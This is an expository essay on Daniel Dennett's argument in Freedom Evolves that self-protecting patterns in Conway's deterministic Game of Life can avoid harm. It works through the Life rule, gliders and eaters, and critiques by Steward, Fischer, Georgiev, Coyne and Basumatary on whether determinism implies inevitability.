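# Dennett's argument that patterns in a deterministic Game of Life can avoid harm

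## Determinism, free will and the Game of Life

In the second chapter of his book on free will, *Freedom Evolves* (2003), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that things in the world can avoid other things even if the past and the laws of nature already fix the whole future. The chapter is called "A Tool for Thinking About Determinism", and its main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which the starting state and one simple rule determine everything that happens. Dennett argues that patterns on this grid can avoid harm. Since "inevitable" means unavoidable, he concludes that a fixed future does not make everything inevitable.

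Dennett (1942–2024) taught at Tufts University in Massachusetts from 1971 to the end of 2022 and was best known for his work on consciousness, religion and evolution, according to The Tufts Daily's *Daniel Dennett, Tufts professor emeritus and renowned philosopher, passes away at 82* (2024). He had already written one book on free will, *Elbow Room: The Varieties of Free Will Worth Wanting* (1984), which grew out of lectures he gave at Oxford in 1983. The subtitle reflects the idea that people mean several different things by free will, and that they can have the kinds they have reason to care about.

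In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett added an evolutionary history. The philosopher John Martin Fischer (2003), reviewing the book, describes this history as an elaborate and openly speculative story in which simple organisms evolve into creatures that respond to reasons and make choices. An important step comes when some of them can think about the future, notice possible threats to their plans, and make choices that avoid them. Dennett calls this ability "evitability", the opposite of inevitability. He told Publishers Weekly (2003) that such a book was needed because people "are terribly afraid of determinism", and this fear distorts how they think about free will and much else. Fischer also thought Dennett had written mainly for general readers and not for meticulous analytic philosophers, which helps to explain why critics have spent so much effort working out exactly what his argument is.

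### Determinism

Dennett defines determinism as the claim that at every moment the world has "exactly one physically possible future", a definition he took from Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher on the other side of the debate. *Determinism and Inevitability* (Steward, 2006), a close critique of Dennett's argument, uses the same definition.

If determinism is true, the exact state of the world at noon today, together with the laws of nature, allows only one afternoon. Whether our world is deterministic is still controversial, and some people think quantum physics has shown that it is not. Dennett does not need to settle the matter, because his claim is about what would follow if determinism were true.

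Determinism is easy to confuse with predictability and with fate. It is a thesis about the laws, and it leaves open whether any finite being could know those laws or use them to work out what happens next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003), a common first reaction to determinism is to think that we have a destiny we cannot avoid, whatever we choose and however hard we try. But determinism does not imply that the outcome would be the same whatever we chose. If a woman takes an umbrella and stays dry in the rain, determinism implies that the past fixed both events. It does not follow that she would have stayed dry without the umbrella, because her choice is part of how the past produces the result.

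This does not resolve the worry, since someone can reply that she could not have left the umbrella at home either. That is true given exactly the actual past and laws. Dennett's answer depends on a broader notion of possibility that lets the starting conditions vary a little, and critics have strongly challenged him on this.

### Compatibilism and incompatibilism

Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. Suppose a man wants to go for a walk, finds the door unlocked and goes out. A compatibilist in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes will say that he went freely, even if physics determined long ago that he would want a walk today, because he did what he wanted and nothing stopped him. Later compatibilists usually require more. A person suffering from hallucinations may also do what she wants with nothing in her way, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia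 of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004), she could hardly be said to act of her own free will.

Incompatibilism is the view that free will is incompatible with determinism. Incompatibilists typically say that a voter choosing between two names on a ballot votes freely only if she could mark either one, given exactly the same past. If determinism is true, she could mark only one, so on this view she does not vote freely, however long she thought about it beforehand.

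Neither view implies that determinism is true or that it is false, and a compatibilist can be agnostic about it. Among incompatibilists, hard determinists accept determinism and reject free will, while libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics) believe in free will and conclude that determinism is false. Van Inwagen is a libertarian.

Many incompatibilists also have an argument that does not depend on whether a voter could have chosen another candidate. If determinism is true, conditions in place long before her birth were enough to produce her vote, so on this view she is not its ultimate source and did not vote freely. Dennett instead attacks the step from "determined" to "inevitable", which concerns what can and cannot be otherwise. His points about avoidance in the Game of Life cannot answer the objection about sources, because whatever a pattern does there traces back to a starting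 grid that the pattern did not help create.

### The Life rule

The British mathematician John Horton Conway devised the Game of Life at the end of the 1960s, and Martin Gardner introduced it to a wide public in *Scientific American* in October 1970. Someone chooses a starting grid and then watches it change without making any further moves.

The grid is made of square cells, like a chessboard that goes on as far as you like. Each cell is either live or dead (Dennett writes ON or OFF). Each has eight neighbours: the four that share a side with it and the four that touch it at a corner. Time goes in steps. To get from one step to the next, count the live neighbours of every cell and apply this rule:

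- If exactly two neighbours are live, the cell stays as it is, live or dead.
- If exactly three are live, the cell is live at the next step, whatever it was before.
- In every other case the cell is dead at the next step.

All the cells change together, so the counts always use the old grid. In *Real Patterns*, an earlier paper on what makes a pattern real, Dennett (1991) calls this one law "the entire physics of the Life world". The law meets his definition of determinism exactly, because each grid has only one possible next grid.

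The smallest pattern that does anything interesting is the blinker, three live cells in a row. Only the fifteen cells in and around the row have live neighbours, so its next state is quick to work out by hand.

| Cells | Now | Live neighbours | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the row | live | 2 | live |
| The two ends of the row | live | 1 | dead |
| Directly above and below the middle | dead | 3 | live |
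| Directly above and below each end (four cells) | dead | 2 | dead |
| Just beyond each end, and diagonally beyond (six cells) | dead | 1 | dead |

The row has become a column. The same count applies to the column, rotated ninety degrees, so at the next step it becomes a row again. The pattern alternates between the two forever unless something runs into it.

Removing one end of the original row leaves two cells with one live neighbour each, so both die and the grid is empty after one step. Each starting grid has only one future under the rule, but two grids that differ by a single cell can have very different futures. The umbrella example makes the same point, but this one is small enough to check by hand.

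The glider has five live cells and travels. Here it is over four steps, with live cells marked #:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

At each step, two of the glider's cells die and two new ones come alive. After two steps the shape is a mirror image of the original, and every four steps it returns to its original shape, one cell further down and one further right. Richard K. Guy found the glider in 1969, according to the *Glider* page of LifeWiki, the reference wiki for Life patterns. It moves at c/4, where c is one cell per step, the fastest that any influence can spread across the grid.

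The Game of Life is deterministic only forwards in time. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, since each cell has three live neighbours. But three live cells in an L shape also turn into that block in one step, and the L can face four ways, so you cannot tell from a block what came before it. Philosophers often define determinism to mean that the state of the world at one time, plus the laws, fixes its state at every other time, including earlier ones. The Life world does not meet that definition, but it does meet the one Dennett borrowed, which concerns only the future. The difference does not weaken his argument, because avoiding something concerns what happens next.

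### Cells and patterns

In the glider diagrams, four of the five cells that were live at step 0 are dead at step 4. The fifth died at step 3 and became live again at step 4. Cells have fixed positions, so none of them moved, yet it is natural to say that one glider moved one cell diagonally.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett explains that the same grid can be described in two ways. At the cell level (his "physical level"), there are only cells turning on and off. At the pattern level (his "design level"), there are persisting things such as blinkers and gliders, which move, collide and get destroyed. He also describes a higher level, the intentional stance, at which one predicts a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

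Predicting what a pattern will do takes less computation at the pattern level than at the cell level. Suppose a glider is alone on a grid of a thousand by a thousand cells, and you want to know where it will be in 400 steps. At the cell level, you apply the rule to a million cells 400 times, while at the pattern level you just divide 400 by four to find that the glider will move a hundred cells down and a hundred across. You could save work at the cell level by ignoring the empty parts of the grid, but knowing which parts are safe to ignore already involves thinking about the glider.

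The two predictions also differ in reliability. The cell-level prediction is always correct unless someone miscounts. The pattern-level prediction holds if nothing gets in the way, but stray debris can break a glider at any time. Dennett thinks this trade-off is worthwhile, and it also leads him to call such patterns real. His test is whether some description of the data is shorter than a list of every dot. Listing the cells on that grid takes a million bits. "One glider, at this place, in this phase, heading this way, and nothing else" takes about 24, once both parties know what a glider is.

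A sceptic might accept all this and still hold that the glider does nothing, since each cell changes because of its eight neighbours and never because of a glider. The computer scientist Russ Abbott largely agrees, arguing in *Emergence Explained* that interactions between higher-level entities always reduce to the primitive forces underneath, but he still counts the entities, and the laws about them, as real. This seems right, and it is enough for Dennett, who needs pattern-level statements to be true but does not need the glider to act on the cells. An open question is whether "this pattern avoided destruction" can be true in the same limited sense as "this glider moved one cell", since "avoided" also refers to something that did not happen.

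For practical reasons, people who build Life patterns have long worked by putting together parts whose behaviour they already know. A ten-by-ten square has 2 to the power of 100 possible starting states, more than a million trillion trillion. Dennett's own figure, which Steward repeats, is 2 to the power of a trillion, for a grid of a million by a million cells. There are too many states to search at random. Johnston and Greene (2022) observe in their textbook *Conway's Game of Life* that most recently discovered patterns build on earlier patterns and techniques.

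Dennett quotes some of the builders' notes, which hardly mention individual cells. In one, the builder has to stop a glider from hitting the remains of an earlier reaction. There is no room for an ordinary eater, a pattern that destroys gliders and then repairs itself, so the builder uses two small stationary patterns instead. Builders often face problems like this. One stray glider can wreck a construction that took months to design, so they have good reason to want parts that can move out of the way, deflect incoming patterns, or repair themselves afterwards. They describe these parts as things that can be harmed and protected, and Dennett moves from this way of talking to his five-line argument that determinism does not imply inevitability.

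## The avoiders Dennett imagines in the Life world

Dennett wants an example in which avoidance happens entirely inside a deterministic world. A builder who keeps a stray glider away from a construction has avoided a loss, but the builder is a person in our world. Dennett therefore needs patterns that protect themselves.

### From protected patterns to self-protecting ones

Dennett borrows a description of the eater from the writer William Poundstone. An eater destroys a glider that runs into it in four steps. A bridge of live cells forms between the two, then dies of overcrowding one step later, taking a piece of both patterns with it. The eater grows its piece back, but the rest of the glider dies out.

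Suppose a builder puts an eater between a stream of gliders and some delicate machinery. The machinery survives, but it would be odd to credit it with avoiding anything, because the builder foresaw the gliders and blocked them. The eater responds to each glider, as a fuse responds to a surge, but it would do the same if there were no machinery behind it.

Dennett next puts the protection inside the pattern. Builders, whom he calls "Life hackers", cannot step in once the grid is running, so, as Steward reports his reasoning, they do well to include self-protecting parts from the start. A construction with its own eaters will survive encounters that would wreck one without them. According to *MAR 10*, a set of Gonzaga University course notes on the chapter, Dennett calls this "the birth of avoidance".

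An avoider is a thing whose response to a threat prevents the threatened harm to it. Many patterns survive without being avoiders. A block alone in an empty region lasts forever, but nothing threatens it. A pattern that a glider misses by two cells is lucky, since it did nothing in response. The definition applies to whole patterns because a cell is no better or worse off for being live. There is no harm until we treat the pattern as one thing that can persist or be destroyed.

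Someone could still object that all the foresight belongs to the builder. Meacham (2014), in *Freedom and the Game of Life*, compares people who set up a starting grid to gods, and Dennett himself writes of "hacker Gods". Dennett has two ways of removing these gods. One is to have the creature do the research and development itself. Conway showed that Life patterns can work as universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given the right program. So a pattern could in principle store information about its surroundings, work out what is likely to hit it, and pick a response. Dennett thinks we would then predict the pattern better from the intentional stance, by asking what it has information about and what it is trying to protect.

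His other way is evolution. According to Gonzaga University, Dennett uses the example of parasitic genes, stretches of DNA that spread without helping the organism that carries them. Lineages have evolved defences against these genes, and biologists naturally describe the result as a problem and its solution, though nobody thought about either. Dennett concludes that evolution can produce creatures with foresight even though it has none itself.

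Foresight is harder in a Life world than in ours. A person can dodge a falling branch because light from the branch reaches the eye before the branch arrives. A glider crossing empty space affects only its own cells and the ones right beside it, so a pattern further away gets no warning. To move aside in time, the pattern would need something like an outpost that is hit by the first glider of a stream and sends a signal that arrives before the rest. The rule permits this, but Dennett is asking his readers to imagine a lot of machinery.

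*Daniel Dennett's Choice*, a review in Logos, objects that Dennett never explains how avoidance, absent in rocks, arose in squirrels. This may be a fair complaint about the book, since Dennett promises a continuous story from mindless matter to free choice, but it matters much less to the argument about inevitability. If a self-protecting pattern avoids harm from a glider, it does so whether someone designed it, it evolved, or its cells fell into place by a very unlikely accident.

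### The argument in five lines

Here is the argument, with Dennett's own five steps in slightly different words:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders that avoid harms.
2. So in some deterministic worlds, some things are avoided.
3. Whatever is avoided is avoidable, or "evitable".
4. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

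To show that some deterministic worlds contain avoiders, Dennett needs only one example, and it need not be our world. He could have used a deterministic copy of it, in which people swerve round potholes and rabbits run from foxes. Nobody would doubt that these people and rabbits avoid things, but readers could doubt that their world was deterministic. Life's rule is explicit, so nobody can doubt that it is deterministic, though readers can doubt that its patterns avoid anything.

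Dennett has Conrad, an imaginary critic who appears throughout the chapter, object that real avoidance has to change something that was going to happen. Dennett replies with the example of a dodged baseball. Steward also has reservations about calling what happens in Life avoidance, but she grants Dennett the premise so that she can examine the rest of his argument.

Moving from avoiders to things that are avoided involves more than a change of grammar, because we use "avoid" in two ways. We can say that a pattern avoided a glider, or that it avoided being wrecked by a glider. Unlike the glider, the wreck does not exist. Only the wreck can matter here, because people call events and outcomes inevitable, not objects. Steward calls an avoided outcome a fate, and she always specifies it with a "that" clause, such as "that Glider G is eaten by Eater E".

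The premise that whatever is avoided is avoidable is hard to dispute. A pattern that avoided being wrecked was able to avoid it, just as a vase that broke was breakable. This is true even by the strictest standard, which asks what can happen given exactly the actual past and laws. Under determinism, only one course of events can happen by that standard, and in this case it includes the pattern avoiding the wreck. Incompatibilists can therefore accept the premise without concern.

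The last step is also sound. If determinism implies inevitability, then everything is inevitable in every deterministic world, so a single exception would refute the implication. The difficulty is in establishing that exception. Dennett has to get from "some things are avoidable" to "not everything is inevitable", and that step depends on a claim about what "inevitable" means.

### Inevitable by whom?

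In *Pulling Our Own Strings*, Reason's interview with him about the book, Dennett says, "Inevitability means unavoidability." He argues that once people think about what avoiding is, they will see that a deterministic world has plenty of it.

Arthur Danto (1971) posed the underlying question before Dennett's book, in a paper also titled *Determinism and Inevitability*. He starts from the claim that calling an event inevitable means at least that it was determined. If it means anything more, he calls the extra part x. Then "inevitable" equals "determined" plus x, and the philosopher's job is to solve for x.

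Dennett answers that inevitability involves an agent, since what is inevitable is inevitable for someone who cannot avoid it. He therefore asks "Inevitable by whom?" and considers the candidates. He rejects the universe as a whole because it is not an agent and has no interest in avoiding anything. He also rejects "anybody", because some creatures in deterministic worlds are skilled avoiders and others are not. He thinks this leaves Conrad with no candidates.

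Dennett's use of the word does mark a real distinction. He points out that a world without determinism can be full of inevitable harms. If you have to cross a field in a thunderstorm and the lightning is deterministic, you may be able to find out when it will strike and time your run accordingly. If the lightning is random, you can only hope, so a strike is unavoidable for you even though it is not determined. In Dennett's sense of the word, then, determinism and inevitability can each occur without the other.

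Steward replies that a word's origin does not settle what it means now. "Impossible" comes from a verb meaning "to be able", and it must once have suggested someone who was unable to do something. People now also apply it to states of affairs that have nothing to do with anyone's abilities. She thinks "inevitable" has developed in the same way. Besides the sense that involves an agent, it has an impersonal sense, which lets us say, without answering "by whom?", that things in the Life world were bound to go just as they did.

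Steward is right about how people use the word "inevitable". If someone sets up a blinker in an empty grid and remarks that it will inevitably be a column at the next step, no listener will ask who was trying to avoid this. She also thinks it is easy to find the meaning Conrad wants. Under determinism, exactly one future is physically possible, and "inevitable" is an ordinary word for an event when nothing else was possible.

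But in the impersonal sense, Danto's x is zero. "Inevitable" then adds nothing to "determined", and "determinism implies inevitability" is true by definition. Much of what makes the slogan frightening comes from the other sense, in which inevitable harms are the ones that happen to us whatever we do. An incompatibilist who retreats to the impersonal sense still has to argue that an event that is inevitable in that sense is not up to us. There are serious arguments for that, but calling the event "inevitable" is not one of them. Dennett's appeal to etymology is useful as a warning against confusing the two senses, but it does not prove that there is only one.

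### Things that never happen

Steward's other objection would stand even if "inevitable" always meant "unavoidable". It is about which things Dennett has shown to be avoidable.

On what she calls the most natural reading, Dennett offers the avoided fates as counterexamples to the claim that everything in a deterministic world is inevitable. She finds some support for this reading in the book, where Dennett remarks that "pointing to particular instances of avoidance as proof of 'evitability' seems odd" and defends doing so.

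In logical notation, ∃x means "there is at least one x such that", ∀x means "for every x", and ¬ means "not". On this reading the middle of the argument goes as follows:

```
∃x Avoided(x)          something is avoided
∃x Avoidable(x)        so something is avoidable
¬∀x ¬Avoidable(x)      so not everything is unavoidable
```

Each line follows from the one above it, but whether the first line is true depends on the range of x, meaning what "something" and "everything" cover. Avoided fates do not happen, so if x ranges only over things that happen, nothing in the range is avoided and the first line is false. For the first line to be true, x has to range over outcomes that might have happened but did not. Philosophers disagree about whether there are any such outcomes, but Steward is willing to grant Dennett that there are.

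Even with these included, the last line does not contradict anything incompatibilists believe. They say that whatever *happens* in a deterministic world is inevitable:

```
∀x (Happens(x) → ¬Avoidable(x))
```

To refute this, Dennett would need an example of something that happens and is also avoidable. His examples are things that are avoided and therefore do not happen, so no example of this kind can help him, however clever the avoider.

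Suppose a teacher says that everyone who took the exam passed. A colleague objects that Tom didn't pass, but Tom was at home with flu. Not everyone in the class passed, but the teacher was talking about the pupils who took the exam, and the colleague has switched to talking about the whole class without noticing.

The same mistake is easy to see in a small Life world. A glider heads for a construction, but a guard built into the construction destroys the glider, and the construction survives.

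| Outcome | Does it happen? | Has Dennett shown that it is avoidable? | Do incompatibilists call it inevitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The glider approaches | yes | no | yes |
| The guard destroys the glider | yes | no | yes |
| The construction survives | yes | no | yes |
| The glider wrecks the construction | no | yes | no |

Dennett and incompatibilists would disagree only about a row with "yes" in every column, and there is no such row. Incompatibilists will agree that the wreck was not inevitable, but they will add that it was impossible.

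The incompatibilist claims that each particular event is inevitable, so showing that some constructions can avoid a certain kind of event does not answer the claim. Gliders wreck some constructions, while others have guards and survive, so being wrecked by a glider is a kind of event that a construction can avoid. Dennett seems to have something like this in mind when he contrasts skilful avoiders with their less talented kin. But the fact that one construction can avoid a wreck does not make it avoidable for another. Vaccination later made smallpox avoidable, but that did not help people who caught it in 1500. Similarly, the wreck of a particular unguarded construction by a particular glider remains as inevitable as before.

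Steward says that on this reading nobody would deny the conclusion, not even the most hardened incompatibilist. That seems right about philosophers but too strong about everybody else. In the Reason interview, Dennett complains that people confuse determinism with fatalism, the idea that something will happen no matter what you do. He calls fatalism "determinism with you left out". The guarded construction is a counterexample to fatalism, just as the woman with the umbrella was, because it would have been wrecked without its guard. This is worth telling the people Dennett was writing for, who are afraid of determinism. But his aim in *Freedom Evolves* is more ambitious. He writes there that "the common association between determinism and inevitability is a mistake", and incompatibilists can accept everything about the guard and still keep that association.

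### A defence from 2023

Basumatary (2023) defends Dennett's conclusion in *Does Determinism imply Inevitability?* (*Journal of the Indian Council of Philosophical Research*). Basumatary argues that some events in our world are avoidable, and that natural selection has made fewer events inevitable over time by giving humans the ability to avoid them. The paper uses the Life world as a model in which simple entities can acquire the ability to avoid harm, and takes their existence to indicate "a practical expression of free will" in a deterministic world.

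The claim about natural selection is right if it means that living things can now deal with more kinds of threat than their ancestors could. It does not follow that a smaller share of events is inevitable in the incompatibilist's sense. If determinism is true, every event today is the only one possible, just as every event was a billion years ago.

Avoiders by themselves do not give us free will. The Logos reviewer objects that thermostats can also achieve what is of value in a range of circumstances, though they do not own the values they serve. A Life pattern with a built-in eater is closer to a thermostat than to a person deciding what to do. Dennett's five lines rightly do not mention free will.

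Basumatary's most distinctive proposal is that inevitability belongs at the design level, which in Life is the level of patterns, and not at the physical level of cells. This does not help, because patterns have no more freedom of movement than cells. The state of every cell fixes which patterns there are and where, so a grid with only one possible history of cells has only one possible history of patterns. Steward's objection still applies. At the pattern level too, the wreck that the guard prevents does not happen, and what does happen is the only thing that could have happened. Steward's paper, published seventeen years earlier, is not among Basumatary's references.

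A better argument starts from the fact that pattern-level descriptions usually leave things out. "A glider is approaching a guarded construction" is true of an enormous number of different grids. In most of them the guard may work, but in others it has already been damaged by debris that the description does not mention. The description is therefore compatible with more than one future, and someone who knows only the description cannot tell which will happen. But these are futures of different grids, and only one future follows from the actual grid. The argument depends on letting the starting conditions vary, so anyone who makes it has to explain why futures that start from other conditions should count as possibilities for this construction. Dennett takes up that problem in his next chapter.

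### The missing premises

To show that something that actually happens is not inevitable, Dennett needs to connect the fate the avoider avoided to the events that took its place. He could naturally reason that if the guard really avoided a wreck, there must have been a real danger of one, so the wreck could have happened. If it could have happened, then the construction's survival, which is an actual event, was not inevitable.

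Steward points out that this line of thought depends on two premises that are not among Dennett's five lines:

- Whatever is avoidable could have come about.
- Where an avoided fate could have come about, not everything that happens is inevitable.

With these added, avoidance is evidence that there were alternatives, and those alternatives make the actual events evitable. This is a much better argument than the one about things that never happen, but it seems to conflict with Dennett's own definition of determinism, on which there is exactly one physically possible future. The construction survives in that future, so it is hard to see how the wreck was also possible.

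To escape the conflict, Dennett has to give "could" a looser sense that allows for small differences in the starting grid. Incompatibilists will then ask why this sense should matter to anyone worried about freedom. Fischer, who agrees with Dennett that people can be morally responsible in a deterministic world, presses this question in his review. He argues that when we think several paths are open to us, we picture them branching off from the actual past, with the laws of nature held fixed. A benefit at the end of a path gives us a reason to act only if we can "get there from here", and in the Life world no path leads from the actual grid to the wreck.

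In *Natural Freedom*, a reply to Fischer and two other critics, Dennett concedes that philosophers can define kinds of free will that are incompatible with determinism, but he argues that those kinds do not matter. Fischer had defended the Basic Argument, which concludes from the fixed past and the fixed laws that nobody in a deterministic world could have done otherwise. Dennett writes that he and Christopher Taylor, with whom he had worked out his account of possibility, chose to sidestep this argument instead of refuting it. The two missing premises therefore depend on the looser sense of "could", and on whether Dennett can show that we use that sense when we say that someone could have done something they did not do.

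## The dodged baseball and what was going to happen

Conrad, Dennett's imaginary critic, rejects his opening premise that patterns in a Life world avoid harm. To avoid something, Conrad says, is to keep an event that was going to happen from happening. In a deterministic world, the starting state and the laws settle everything that is going to happen, and all of it happens. If a construction survives an approaching glider, the glider was never going to wreck it, so the construction had nothing to avoid.

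Dennett replies with the example of a baseball that flies at your face, so you duck. Anyone would say you avoided the ball, but Dennett asks in what sense it was going to hit you. Light from the ball reached your eyes and triggered mechanisms that evolved for such situations, and these moved your head. Steward quotes his conclusion that the ball was "never really going to" hit you, precisely because its approach caused you to duck. On this view, you can avoid an event that was never going to happen.

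Dennett is right to reject Conrad's definition of avoiding as changing what was going to happen, because nobody could do that, with or without determinism. *Evolution Beyond Determinism* (Brincker, 2015) quotes a passage from *Elbow Room* in which Dennett argues that nobody can change history, and that determinism is not the reason. The future is whatever will happen, whether or not anything determines it. Suppose a random event in your brain makes you duck. Nobody could have predicted it, but the ball still misses, so a miss is what was going to happen.

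Conrad's definition sounds right because "going to" also has a looser sense, which describes where things are heading if nothing intervenes. "I was going to phone you, but I forgot" can be true although the call never took place. In this sense, the ball was going to hit you until you ducked. Dennett could have accepted Conrad's definition on this reading and kept his example. Instead he uses the strict sense, in which the ball was never going to hit you. But it was never going to hit a spectator in the back row either, so he has to explain why you avoided it and the spectator did not.

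### Compared with what?

When we say that someone avoided a harm, we are comparing what happened with a baseline. Consider a deterministic world at the moment the ball leaves the pitcher's hand, about half a second before it reaches the batter. The batter then ducks, and the ball passes over him. Whether he avoided a blow depends on which baseline we use.

Conrad compares the miss with the actual future. The state of the world when the ball is released, together with the laws of nature, already fixes the miss, so he is comparing the miss with itself. He finds no difference and concludes that the batter avoided nothing. This comparison gives the same result for every event in every world, so it cannot distinguish the batter from the spectator.

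We can instead ask what would have happened without the response. If the pitch, the wind and the batter's stance had been the same but he had not ducked, the ball would have hit him in the face, so he avoided a blow. The spectator in the back row avoided nothing, because the ball would have come nowhere near that row even if the spectator had done nothing. Determinism does not prevent this comparison. It even helps, because once we specify exactly what is different, deterministic laws determine a single outcome, whereas chancy laws might determine only the odds.

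In a deterministic world, the state at the moment of release fixed that the batter would duck, so a history in which he doesn't duck must differ in some other way too, such as his glancing at the crowd. Saying that the ball would have hit him if he hadn't ducked therefore compares the actual world with a slightly different one. An engineer who says that a bridge would have fallen without its middle pier makes the same kind of comparison, and nobody thinks determinism makes the engineer wrong. Steward rejects Dennett's account of "could have" but is willing to treat "would have" sentences in roughly this way, by imagining similar worlds that differ in the stated respect. The batter's case needs only a "would have", and whether the ball could have hit him, given everything exactly as it was, is a separate dispute.

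The comparison should leave out every response to the ball, not only the batter's duck. Suppose a coach is standing behind the batter, ready to pull him down by the collar if he fails to duck. The batter ducks and the coach does nothing. The batter surely avoided the ball, even though the coach would have made it miss if he hadn't ducked. Leaving out the coach's response as well gives this result, because the ball would then have hit him. If there is instead a net that hangs in front of the batter all afternoon, it is not a response to this pitch, so it stays in the comparison. The ball would not have reached him in any case, and his duck was unnecessary. Both results match what we would ordinarily say.

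John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, writes in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (2002) that evitability assumes a normal course of events, some of which a creature may avoid. This suggests another baseline, which is what normally happens to something that lacks the equipment to avoid harm. A scarecrow in the batter's place would be hit in the face by the ball. An animal species without a dodging reflex will suffer injuries that its descendants with the reflex escape.

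This baseline suits Dennett's historical claim that evolution has made more and more harms evitable, since that claim compares kinds of creature across time. It is less useful for a single pitch, because what counts as normal can change. Most people duck, so among people a miss is the normal outcome. By that standard, a batter who ducks has avoided nothing, and being hit because he froze would be the unusual outcome. Choosing scarecrows or remote ancestors as the standard gives the right answer, but that choice needs a reason. McCarthy leaves it as an interesting question when there are normal events that creatures can sometimes avoid.

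Dennett adds that the converse of an evitability is an opportunity, and that both depend on a distinction between acting and not acting. A fly ball lands on the grass if the fielders stand still, so a fielder who runs and catches it has taken an opportunity, just as a batter who dodges a ball has avoided a harm. This distinction doesn't exist at the cell level of a Life world, because every cell applies the rule at every step, whether it is part of a motionless block or a glider. We can draw it only at the pattern level, where we can separate a pattern's response from what would have reached the pattern if it had not responded.

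On the baseline without responses, it is therefore true that this batter avoided this ball, even in a deterministic world. But this doesn't establish the premise Steward found missing from Dennett's five lines, that whatever is avoidable could have come about. She thinks we must either call what goes on in the Life world avoidance, and accept that an avoidable fate may be one that could not have come about, or insist that avoidable fates must be possible, and deny that the Life world contains genuine avoidance. She calls the choice largely terminological, which is right as far as the dispute with incompatibilists goes. But the first option lets us keep a word for the difference between a batter who ducks and one who is lucky, and people in a deterministic world would need that word as much as we do.

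### Zeus, stones and soap bubbles

*Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will* (Georgiev 2021) uses probabilities to argue that this notion of avoidance is too weak. Someone sees a stone on the road, realizes that he could trip over it and break his leg, and walks round it. Georgiev takes Dennett to be redefining free will as this sort of avoidance. In a deterministic theory, though, every outcome has a probability of either one or zero given the exact state of the world. Tripping is unavoidable if its probability is one and impossible if its probability is zero, and Georgiev says that nothing we do can make a difference in either case.

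He compares the walker to the ancient Greeks who prayed to Zeus not to strike them with lightning. Zeus does not exist, so the probability that he would strike anybody was always zero, and crediting the Greeks with free will for avoiding his anger would be meaningless. Every physical process "avoids" what is impossible for it, so if that were enough for free will, everything would have it.

The same idea lies behind his proposed measure of free will, which uses Shannon's formula for information:

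```
F = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)
```

The sum is taken over the possible outcomes of a choice and measured in bits. Someone who is equally likely to pick vanilla or chocolate ice cream exercises one bit of free will. With odds of 75 to 25, the figure falls to about 0.8. The batter in a deterministic world ducks with a probability of one, so he exercises zero bits. Including being hit as another outcome doesn't change this, because an outcome with a probability of zero adds nothing to the sum.

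The measure does what Georgiev designed it to do, and a compatibilist can accept its value of zero for the batter. But the claim that nothing the batter does makes a difference is mistaken. The blow has a probability of zero given a state of the world that includes his eyes, his nerves and his habit of ducking. If we remove his response, the probability becomes one, whereas removing the Greeks' prayers leaves the probability that Zeus strikes them at zero. By this comparison, the batter counts as an avoider, but the worshippers do not, nor does any process that merely fails to do the impossible.

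Georgiev's own biology also fits badly with the idea that avoidance needs indeterminism. He holds that the nerve pathways carrying signals from the senses and to the muscles work deterministically, and need to, because a gazelle whose legs responded to its brain only some of the time would soon die. He assigns no free will to these pathways and places indeterminism in the cortex, where it lets the gazelle jump left or right unpredictably. But the gazelle only has to be unpredictable to lions, and a deterministic process too complicated for them to follow would do just as well.

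A soap bubble is a harder case than Zeus. If you move your hand quickly towards one, the air ahead of your hand may push the bubble aside. The threat caused the movement, and the movement prevented the bursting, so the bubble meets the definition of an avoider. A compatibilist can accept it as a very poor one, or can ask for more than a single success. The same bubble will drift onto a pin as readily as away from one. The batter ducks under a high ball, leans back from a close one and stays put for one that is going wide, so his movements vary with where the danger is. This difference lies in how the two are built and does not depend on how either came to exist.

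*Why would Mother Nature bother?*, a hostile review of *Freedom Evolves* in the London Review of Books, makes a broader version of the complaint. Dennett writes in the book that a wholly determined process can produce more and more of something that "looks for all the world" like avoidance, and the reviewer stresses "looks". On this reading, Dennett counts a creature as an agent whenever treating it as one helps an observer predict its behavior, so no principled line separates the cat that wants its dinner from the rock that goes away when you kick it.

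This objection has some force against Dennett's account of beliefs and preferences, which depends on what observers can usefully predict, but avoidance need not depend on that. Whether the ball would have hit the batter if he had not ducked is a matter of fact, even if nobody is watching. It is also a matter of fact that the kicked rock does not avoid the foot, since it moves only because the foot has already struck it.

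### An evolved response

The biologist Jerry Coyne discusses the baseball in *Did freedom evolve?* (2010), a post on his blog Why Evolution Is True. He enjoyed Dennett's book but thought its central argument was a kind of conjuring trick. He accepts that evolution may explain why we turn our heads away from a ball, since those who did not left fewer descendants. But he argues that the turn is still molecules obeying physics, and "in the end, we didn't really choose to turn our head". Coyne takes free will to require that a person could have made more than one choice, and he does not think dodging a ball meets that requirement.

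He is right that the dodge is not a choice. Dennett agrees about reflexes. He told McCarthy in a 2003 email that blinking involves no significant free will. According to the Logos review, he contrasts "situation-action machines", which follow built-in rules of the form "when this happens, do that", with "choice machines", which consider several responses and evaluate which would be best. The baseball example is meant to show that something in a deterministic world can avoid a harm, and a situation-action machine can do that.

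A physical explanation of the dodge is also compatible with its being avoidance. Coyne himself says that our neurons and brain make us swivel our skulls "to avoid collision". He is describing how the avoidance works, which is no evidence that it did not happen, just as a diagram of the heart is no evidence that hearts do not pump.

Coyne's deeper complaint is that Dennett has quietly replaced the free will people wanted with something else. In a reply under the post, the philosopher Russell Blackford says that people often have the ability to plan, deliberate and act on their own values, and that this is well worth having. He does not see why anyone would want the freedom to act in ways that did not express those values. That is a reasonable defence of compatibilism, but it rests on planning and values, which go far beyond ducking. The baseball example should not satisfy a reader looking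 for free will, just as it did not satisfy Coyne.

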